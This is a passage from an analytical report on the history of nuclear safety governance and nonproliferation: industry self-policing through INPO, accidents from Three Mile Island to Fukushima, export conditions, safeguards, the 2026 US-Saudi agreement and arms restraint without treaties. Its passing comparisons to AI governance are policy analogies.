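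Kennedy's officials saw that the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan, which Soviet officials could read. This was a way to influence Soviet safety by example, without negotiation. The Soviet Union did develop its own locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American example influenced them. In 1971 the two governments also signed an agreement in which each promised to maintain and improve its precautions against accidental or unauthorized use, and to notify the other immediately of any accident that risked causing a nuclear war. The agreement let each country choose its own methods and provided for no inspections.

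None of these measures reduced the number of weapons. The American stockpile grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile later grew larger than that. Safety devices may have made a large arsenal easier to keep. Sandia warned in a 1959 study, which the National Security Archive published, that an accidental explosion could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness and nuclear capability."

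The number of weapons also affects the risk of an accident. Suppose that each weapon meets Walske's limit for normal conditions, one in a billion over its lifetime, and serves for ten years. An arsenal of 10,000 such weapons has a risk of about one in a million per year, and an arsenal of 30,000 has three times that. Limiting the number of weapons lowers this total risk, but during the years when its arsenal grew fastest, the United States pursued only better design, which lowers the risk from each weapon.

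### Private reactors and public insurance

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and operate reactors under federal license. Electric utilities could afford to build reactors but feared that one accident could bankrupt them. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million.

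Congress filled part of the gap the same year with the Price–Anderson Act. The government promised up to $500 million for each accident on top of the private insurance, and the Act capped total liability at $560 million, or 8% of the property damage in the study's worst case. Investors agreed to take part in nuclear power only after the state had limited their losses, even though supporters of private funding claim as one of its advantages that investors bear the losses.

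In 1975 Congress began to shift the cost back to the industry. After a serious accident at any plant, every owner would have to contribute up to $5 million for each of its reactors. This gave each company a financial interest in how well the others ran their plants. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the coverage required under the Act at about $660 million. The total has since grown to about $16 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the law to 2065. A cap on liability may weaken an owner's reason to spend money on safety, though an owner can still lose the reactor.

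### Paperwork and people at Three Mile Island

The main federal rules for quality control at nuclear plants, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, date from 1970. Their 18 criteria cover design, purchasing, construction, testing and operation. A company must have someone other than the original designer check each design. It must trace its parts, keep records, and find and correct the causes of significant faults. Its quality staff must be independent enough to put safety ahead of cost and schedule, and its auditors may not audit their own work. A company can hire contractors for much of this but remains responsible for the result.

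These rules cover only equipment classed as important to safety. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the job of regulating it to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC inherited the rules and many of the staff.

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them down because their instruments suggested the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive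 material, so people nearby received only small doses of radiation.

The relief valve and the backup valve behind it were both exempt from the strictest rules, each because the other was there. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also turned down the emergency pumps, but nobody gave the crew at Three Mile Island a clear warning.

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In *Attitudes and Practices*, a chapter of its report, the commission judged that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. It found problems with the operators, the company's managers and the regulator. The company's training program had met federal standards, but the commission considered those standards "shallow,"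 according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The largest fine the law allowed was $155,000.

The Kemeny Commission also found that the NRC could postpone a difficult problem by labeling it "generic," meaning common to many plants, because no single plant then had to solve it before getting a license. The agency had been reluctant to apply new standards to old reactors, and its huge body of rules encouraged companies to focus on compliance rather than safety. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* therefore recommended both strict regulation and standards of excellence that the industry would set and police itself.

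### How the industry inspects itself

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The fullest public description of its methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential panel that considered INPO in 2011 as a model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for a single visit.

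The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which leads to a shutdown. At an annual conference, its president privately told the utilities' chief executives every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 then had to explain it to the others. At the dinner for all attendees, INPO named only the plants with the top grade. About 40% of plants received a 1 and most of the others a 2. Keeping the grades confidential makes it easier for companies to admit problems, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from learning its grade.

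Membership in INPO is legally voluntary, as the testing of American AI models has mostly been, but leaving would be expensive. The utilities' mutual insurer charges lower premiums for plants with good grades, and its board would consider canceling the insurance of a company that left. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 with a section by INPO, the insurer now receives copies of the inspection reports. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership.

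The regulator, the NRC, provides the legal force behind INPO, which meets with it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. INPO's most famous case began in December 1984, when its inspectors reported safety problems throughout the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, and a panel of industry executives condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs. Pressure from other executives eventually mattered, but it had not fixed the plant in more than two years, and the shutdown required a government order.

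The Deepwater Horizon commission contrasted INPO with the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for offshore drilling and also lobbied for the oil companies. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to require only what almost every company could easily meet. INPO does not lobby, and it pays its experts about as much as the industry would. The commission still concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but not replace it.

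### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

American plants have improved since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by 2010. According to slides by Ellis, a former president of INPO, a typical reactor went from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and workers' collective radiation dose fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. These figures measure reliability and routine exposure. They suggest that the risk of a meltdown has fallen too, but meltdowns are too rare to measure that risk directly.

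The political scientist Joseph Rees gave INPO much of the credit in *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterward. The title refers to the companies' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. INPO could use this fear because every American utility with a reactor had joined. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 MIT study also linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output.

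INPO's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed. All the utilities joined at about the same time, so there are no American plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also became much more intrusive after 1979. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities and a strong independent regulator as well as INPO. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements that opposed the plants and learned enough engineering to find faults in them.

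Changes in ownership may also have improved safety. After states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect. The sales at least do not appear to have made the reactors more dangerous, which some officials had feared.

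INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, pointed out that INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the federal rules must have fallen below INPO's first. By this reasoning, every long shutdown for poor safety is also a failure by INPO. This test is demanding but fair, because INPO promises excellence. The industry most likely improved because INPO, the insurers and the regulator reinforced one another, and there is little evidence that INPO could have achieved this alone.

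### Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a safety test. At low power, boiling cooling water could speed up the reaction in this type of reactor, and inserting the control rods could briefly do the same. Explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months. Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year, and British officials restricted the sale of sheep from some Welsh hill farms until 2012.

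American quality control had no influence on this. The Soviet Union designed its own reactors, needed no American license or insurance, and kept its accidents secret. Soviet engineers had noticed the problem with the control rods during tests in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. Other governments learned of the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected radioactivity on 28 April. In the earlier calculation of joint risk, American companies had reduced *p*, their own country's probability of disaster, but *q* still depended on the Soviet Union.

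Chernobyl also hurt the nuclear industry in countries with much better reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and their government closed the country's plants. Reactor operators around the world now had the same reason to watch one another that American utilities had discovered in 1979.

### Peer review without penalties

In September 1986, months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring prompt notice of an accident that could spread radiation across borders and the other arranging emergency help. Plant operators from East and West met in Moscow in May 1989 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which copied INPO's method of confidential visits by experts from other plants. Many Soviet-built plants admitted foreign engineers for the first time. INPO still runs the association's Atlanta center and treats its own visits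 to American plants as the association's peer reviews.

This is one of the best examples of American safety methods spreading without a treaty, but they spread only after a disaster had shown Soviet operators that they needed help. Their spread also depends on a free exchange of information, which rules meant to protect a country's technology can restrict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 report acknowledges that increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what INPO shares with the association.

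The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, made some of the same aims legally binding. Each member must have a regulator that is separate from the promotion of nuclear power, assess the safety of its plants, and prepare for emergencies. The convention sets few technical standards. Every three years, members submit reports on themselves and question one another about them. No inspectors check the reports, and there are no penalties for a poor one. Supporters hoped that states would be more candid without the threat of punishment, but a government will probably leave out weaknesses it does not recognize.

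On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner had prepared for waves of less than 6 meters, although its engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 meters. Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the owner belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but neither membership had made the owner build a higher wall or move the generators. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention required the two functions to be separate.

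The operators' association had focused more on how crews ran their plants than on whether the plants could survive extreme events. After Fukushima it began to review aspects of plant design and preparations for severe accidents, and promised more frequent visits. Japanese utilities set up their own body modeled on INPO in 2012, and the government created a more independent regulator.

The convention changed less. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required new plants to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and older plants to move toward the same goal. The United States and other countries opposed it. In February 2015 the members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which stated similar principles but was not legally binding. Peer review had spread good methods, but it had not made reluctant owners or governments act on known dangers. By opposing the amendment,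 the United States helped keep the convention reliant on peer review.

### The American system since 2024

The United States has since begun to loosen the regulation that supported its nuclear industry's self-policing. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to help bring new reactors into use while protecting the public, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. A separate Energy Department program aimed to have new reactor designs sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026.

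There is a reasonable case for reform, because Congress and the NRC wrote many of their requirements for large reactors of a familiar type and because delay has drawbacks. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends ending mandatory hearings and focusing the agency's expert safety committee on new or high-risk questions. It also calls for adequate staffing in key NRC offices, so its proposals go beyond deregulation. Critics worry more about the agency's independence. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, cites a joint warning by three former NRC chairs that the latest changes leave reactor workers and nearby residents less protected.

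The changes also affect INPO. Camacho reports that NRC chair Ho Nieh has defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." But the industry's safety culture developed under a strict regulator, among utilities that had all joined INPO. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in the Energy Department's program belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers.

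Some of the others may join. Oklo, one of the nine, said it hoped to do so as early as 2026, and INPO was in talks with most of the leading companies outside the program. However, an adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Yet the NRC was itself relying on the industry to police itself. Insurers may eventually push the newcomers to join, since they use INPO's standards to decide whether to insure a reactor and how much to charge.

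## Nuclear exports as a source of influence

From the mid-1950s, the US government required foreign buyers of American reactors and fuel to admit inspectors and to promise not to make weapons with what they bought. This was much more than American reactor operators asked of foreign colleagues, with whom they shared safety methods in return for little except candor. These conditions gave Washington real influence for about twenty years, while its customers had few other places to buy.

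### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly for secrecy to protect. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that governments share nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful uses under a new international agency, a program that became known as Atoms for Peace. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed exports to countries that signed an "agreement for cooperation." By the end of 1955 the United States had negotiated 22 of these agreements, and at one time it had them with more than 40 countries, according to *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

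By the 1970s most of the agreements had similar terms. The buyer guaranteed that it would not use the material for weapons or any other nuclear explosive, and would not pass it on without permission. The United States could demand records and carry out inspections. If the buyer broke the terms, the United States could end the agreement and ask for its material back. In 1963 the United States began handing the inspections over to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments had founded in 1957 after Eisenhower's proposal. The agreements restricted the United States' customers but did not limit the arsenal of its rival, the Soviet Union, so a country following a national strategy could sign them freely.

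The physics of reactor fuel made this kind of influence possible. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in most reactors and many bombs. American-type reactors need fuel with 3% or 4% uranium-235, and bombs need a much higher concentration. An enrichment plant can produce either. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. American officials in the late 1970s estimated that a bomb took about 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 10 kilograms of plutonium. If a supplier sells ready-made fuel, its customers can generate electricity without owning either kind of plant.

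Fuel gave the United States more lasting influence than reactors did, because a utility buys a reactor once and then needs fuel for decades. Until the mid-1970s, three plants in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, which the government had built to make weapons material, supplied most of the enriched uranium for power reactors outside the communist countries. American companies also accounted for 86% of reactor exports in the non-communist world from 1970 to 1973, according to GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980). Fuel from the taxpayer-financed plants contributed a good deal to those sales.

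The controls were weak at first, which *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance* (Brennan 2025) attributes to the lack of established rules for civilian nuclear trade. GAO's *Obstacles to U.S. Ability To Control and Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982) described the U.S. government's central computer system for tracking exports of highly enriched uranium as incomplete and inaccurate. Sellers also could not ensure that their customers were careful. General Electric designed the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, but its Japanese owner decided how high a tsunami to prepare for.

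### India's peaceful explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS. DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a report by campaigners against reactor exports, puts the cost at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as foreign aid. The United States provided the heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium instead of enriched fuel, so India did not depend on American enrichment plants to keep CIRUS running. Reactors of this type are also very good at producing plutonium.

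India promised to use the heavy water only for research into and use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes," but the parties had not settled whether an explosion could be peaceful. Indian officials thought it could. This view was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had a program to study digging canals and harbors with nuclear explosives. In 1970 the State Department told India that it would not accept any explosive made with plutonium from CIRUS as a peaceful use. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. But India already had the reactor and the heavy water, and it had built its own reprocessing plant.

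On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, which it understood its promise of peaceful use to allow. The plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor, and the IAEA had inspected neither the reactor nor the reprocessing plant. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent from the American embassy in New Delhi that day, Schneider (1974) reviewed what Indian officials had said beforehand. They had spoken openly of studying such explosions, and the cable concluded, "We find no dissimulation here."

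The test still surprised Washington. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that the suppliers had seen warning signs. Canadian officials noticed around 1970 that India had stopped releasing figures on plutonium production. In 1973 an American scientist posted to India became suspicious when the country's main nuclear research center kept him out, even though Indian authorities had approved his experiment there. Analysts in Washington did not follow up such leads because the Nixon administration gave the subject low priority. In January 1974 the embassy thought an early test was less likely than it had in previous years. The export relationship produced useful clues but did not oblige anyone to investigate them.

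Canada stopped supplying India with reactor fuel and equipment as a penalty for its nuclear test. The Soviet Union had tried to discourage the test, but it did not want to offend India and replaced Canada as a supplier.

### The suppliers agree on rules

The United States responded by opening talks in 1974 with competing exporters, including the Soviet Union, on common conditions of sale. These exporters became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Under the guidelines they published in February 1978, members were to require IAEA inspection of what they sold and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they are still a negotiated limit. Trade rivals, two of them also military rivals, agreed to restrict their own sales so that a buyer could not get looser conditions by turning to another seller.

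The United States and Canada also used their position as suppliers to bring countries into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. After the Indian test, they threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that had not ratified it. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified the treaty within about two years.

Congress then acted on its own, passing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, which required most customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, including those that did not involve the United States. The act also extended American rights to approve fuel reprocessing and required the president to renegotiate existing agreements to match. Most customers did not want to renegotiate. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found that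 the effort had strained relations with some partners and that much of it remained unfinished.

Customers had learned that Washington could change the terms of a sale after they had built their reactors. Some insisted on a clause in their fuel contracts that let them cancel at no charge if the United States added more conditions by law. India had a particular grievance because the United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel its power station at Tarapur for 30 years. The new law required India to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. India refused, and France took over as supplier in 1982.

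### How much business the law cost

The American share of the nuclear market fell sharply in the 1970s.

| American share of the non-communist market | At its height | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor exports | 86% (1970–73) | Under 50% (1974–79) |
| Enriched uranium for foreign reactors | Near monopoly (until the mid-1970s) | 71% of needs under contract (1979); 43% expected by 1990 |

The 1978 law cannot have caused most of the decline, which began years earlier. In the early 1970s several European countries signed fuel contracts with the Soviet Union. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed the enrichment company Urenco in 1971, and France and its partners set up another, Eurodif, in 1973. The Arab oil embargo that year made depending on one energy supplier seem even more dangerous.

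American commercial decisions also helped to drive foreign buyers away. Under the old contracts, the government supplied whatever fuel a reactor needed for up to 30 years, at 180 days' notice. In 1973 it began to require customers to order fixed amounts eight years ahead, pay part of the price in advance, and pay for the fuel even if they did not take it. Officials chose these terms partly to suit the private enrichment industry they hoped to create. Then orders exceeded the plants' capacity, and in August 1974 the government stopped accepting new customers for almost four years.

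Reactor makers also faced new competitors, some of which had learned to build reactors from American technology. GAO reported that the 1978 law's effect on exports "could not be specifically determined." But some foreign buyers cited American non-proliferation policy among their reasons for buying elsewhere, and GAO thought it put American companies at some disadvantage. The law probably sped up a decline that had larger causes. It also came after the United States had lost the monopoly that would have given it force.

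According to GAO, one benefit of the new European plants was that a country able to buy fuel from several suppliers had less excuse to build its own enrichment plant. But commercial enrichment also spread knowledge of how to enrich uranium. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch company that served Urenco, took centrifuge designs home in the mid-1970s, and Pakistan used them in its weapons program.

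The United States' early lead in nuclear technology did not guarantee it influence fifty years later, by which time it had become a dependent customer. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1992) reported that US imports of Soviet uranium grew 17-fold in the five years to 1991. EFI Foundation's *Fuel Supply for Nuclear Energy Production* (2024) found that reactors elsewhere in the world, including the United States, still needed Russian plants to produce enough fuel.

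### South Korea and Taiwan

American pressure did stop two weapons programs in East Asia. President Park Chung Hee of South Korea began one in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 American officials told Park's government that the purchase would endanger American loans for its next power reactor, and perhaps the alliance. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also objected, and South Korea canceled the French plant in January 1976.

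Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same type as India's. It also depended on American fuel for its power stations and American weapons for its defense. In 1976 and 1977 the United States pressed Taiwan to give up reprocessing. Taiwan agreed, but secretly resumed the work in the 1980s. Washington knew this largely because Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was informing the CIA. After Chang left for the United States in January 1988, American officials made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

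These are the best cases for a supplier's influence, and they show that the same reactor can lead to a different outcome when the buyer depends on its supplier. But the United States used threats, so this was not soft power. The threats concerned troops and weapons as well as fuel, and few customers rely on a supplier for their survival. India did not rely on one in this way. The United States gave Pakistan aid but began to phase it out in April 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States soon needed Pakistan's help more than it wanted to stop the plant. Aid resumed in the early 1980s, and Pakistan continued to enrich uranium.

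### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty added

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, filled some of the gaps in the supply agreements. Its ban covered any nuclear explosive, which removed the ambiguity India used. Members without nuclear weapons also accepted IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether a country has diverted civilian material to weapons. These safeguards applied to all their peaceful nuclear activities, regardless of supplier, so a customer that switched from American to Soviet fuel remained under inspection. In return, members were to help one another with civilian nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

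Safeguards work much like a bank audit. Inspectors take the amount of material in a plant at the last count, add what has arrived since, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for is rarely zero, because nobody can measure it perfectly. If a reprocessing plant handles 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, they could miss 50 kilograms, enough for five bombs by the American estimate. Cameras and seals reduce the problem but do not remove it, so suppliers have tried to limit the number of such plants as well as inspect them.

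It is hard to say how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today. But the governments most willing to sign were those that did not want nuclear weapons, and American alliances gave many of them less reason to want one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty also lets members leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

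### The gap that Iraq found

Iraq joined the treaty and used its membership to hide a weapons program. Inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center. In 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor there before it started up, and Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. One of its methods used large electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had done. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material in them.

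UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's defeat gave them much wider powers. Before then, they had looked for material missing from declared stocks and had little means of finding undeclared plants. American intelligence had done little better, since the wartime bombing plans listed only a few of the sites that inspectors later found. In 1990 Iraq had also begun an emergency effort to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied, but the war interrupted it.

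The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement completed in 1997 that a country can add to its existing safeguards. According to Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the protocol lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear program but hold no nuclear material, such as laboratories and centrifuge factories. Inspectors can also take environmental samples over a wide area to look for traces of secret work, and ask to see undeclared sites. The country must also report its research and relevant imports.

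The United States pushed hard for the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections, and 144 countries have ratified it. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require countries to adopt the protocol, and a government that has adopted it can stop applying it. Iran did so in 2021, three years after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal under which Iran had accepted the inspections.

### Whether civilian aid leads to weapons

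India and Iraq are suggestive cases, but most countries that received nuclear aid never tried to build a bomb. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argued that aid trains scientists and makes a bomb look cheaper and more feasible, so leaders are more tempted to pursue one in a crisis.

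Critics replied that this treats very different kinds of help alike. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, found that the danger came mainly from sensitive aid, such as enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programs had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. They had more technical ability, but outsiders were also more likely to notice a weapons effort and could respond by withholding reactor fuel and equipment.

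Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. Statistical methods can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The findings are easier to reconcile if the type of export matters more than the number of agreements. A power reactor that needs foreign fuel leaves its owner dependent on the supplier. India's research reactor, which ran on natural uranium, gave the country plutonium and experience while leaving it fairly independent.

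*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that Atoms for Peace shows how international frameworks spread a dangerous technology to countries determined to use it for weapons. It recommends that the United States deny AI capability to its adversaries instead. The risk is real, but India's CIRUS reactor is weak evidence against negotiated limits. India got the reactor through deals with two friendly suppliers who hoped to gain influence, years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines existed.

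### The Saudi agreement

In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia after more than a decade of talks. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the agreement would last about 30 years and allow the sale of American-designed reactors worth tens of billions of dollars. Washington had long asked Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and to give up enrichment and reprocessing, which the United Arab Emirates had given up in its own 2009 agreement. The Saudis refused, and the Trump administration dropped the demands.

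The agreement allows enrichment only after the two governments have studied it for two years and agreed in writing. Any plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5%, or to as much as 20% after a further study. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Press reports describe a plant that Americans would build and run as a "black box" to keep Saudi Arabia from acquiring the technology. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, warns that Saudi Arabia could seize such a plant if relations broke down.

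In place of the protocol, the United States and Saudi Arabia have agreed on their own safeguards, which the IAEA would apply. Inspectors could enter covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there, and take samples. But the safeguards cover only sites where the two countries work together. They apparently give inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere, which was the weakness Iraq exploited. This is a particular concern in Saudi Arabia because its crown prince said in 2018 that the country would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

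According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), administration officials say these extra provisions more than make up for any shortcomings. Saudi officials have long said that they could turn to China or Russia, whose standards differ. This argument is reasonable for reactors, for which Saudi Arabia has sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but weaker for enrichment. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes Russia and China, agreed that buyers of enrichment technology should have the Additional Protocol or a comparable arrangement approved by the IAEA. Neither Russia nor China has sold this technology to Saudi Arabia. The United States had pushed for the 2011 rule, which protects strict suppliers from being undercut. Other suppliers now have less reason to follow it.

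President Trump has since added to the confusion by writing online that the deal did not allow enrichment and that approval depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. The agreement's text provides a path to enrichment and does not require Saudi Arabia to join the accords. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by AGSI, a research institute on the Arab Gulf states, predicts that the agreement will take effect later that month. The incoming Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could still try to make exports depend on the Additional Protocol. An earlier Congress set similar conditions on nuclear exports to China.

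## Pauses and cuts made without a treaty

Export conditions could not limit the Soviet arsenal, but the United States could try to do so without a treaty by holding back some of its own weapons and inviting Moscow to do the same. These reciprocal unilateral measures suit a government that dislikes treaties, because a president can order most of them without a negotiated text or a Senate vote. The two countries tried them repeatedly from the 1950s on. Some offers got a response within days, while others got none. After one unanswered offer, the Soviet Union secretly expanded the kind of program the United States had just given up.

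### The case for acting without an agreement

Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Reagan, argued for arms restraint without a treaty in October 1984, when the United States had not ratified a nuclear arms agreement for more than a decade. In the agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984), he proposed that each side announce restraint as its own national policy, preferably after private talks with the other. He found a precedent in a 1933 speech by Winston Churchill, who preferred quiet exchanges to disarmament conferences: "If you will not do this, we shall not have to do that."

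Adelman expected parallel restraint to produce results sooner than treaties and to be easier to change later. It would also avoid long disputes over which weapons to include. He wrote that formal talks sometimes kept obsolete weapons in service because governments wanted to bargain with them. NATO had recently decided on its own to withdraw 2,400 nuclear weapons, and he thought it would not have done so if that had required a treaty. But he wanted parallel restraint to supplement treaties, not replace them. He also opposed any halt to American programs that did not depend on what Moscow did, comparing it to a labor union scrapping its strike fund before negotiating.

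A critical essay in The New York Review of Books in early 1985 found the idea of arms limits without a treaty far-fetched. It argued that if two governments could not verify a written limit, they could not verify an unwritten one either, and that if they could agree on parallel policies by talking, they could also write them down. The first argument is hard to answer. The second is weaker, because an American treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and a president may be able to promise a rival something that the Senate would reject or delay for years.

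In 1998, the US Senate and the Russian parliament were both holding up treaties. *Arms Control without Treaties*, a Stanford report from that year (Bunn and Holloway 1998), reviewed reciprocal measures since 1953 and described three strategies. Under graduated reciprocation, a country takes a series of friendly steps and invites its rival to respond in any way it likes. It might remove 50 warheads from its missiles, let satellites observe the removal, and promise to remove more. Under tit-for-tat, it would remove the 50 and then wait to see what the rival did. Under conditional reciprocity, it would offer to remove 100 warheads only if the rival also removed 100.

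Most of the successes were conditional. Bunn and Holloway suggest that a leader who attaches a condition can answer critics at home more easily, and that a specific request is more likely to get the rival bureaucracy's attention. They also believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional measures of the 1960s, so these were less unilateral than they looked.

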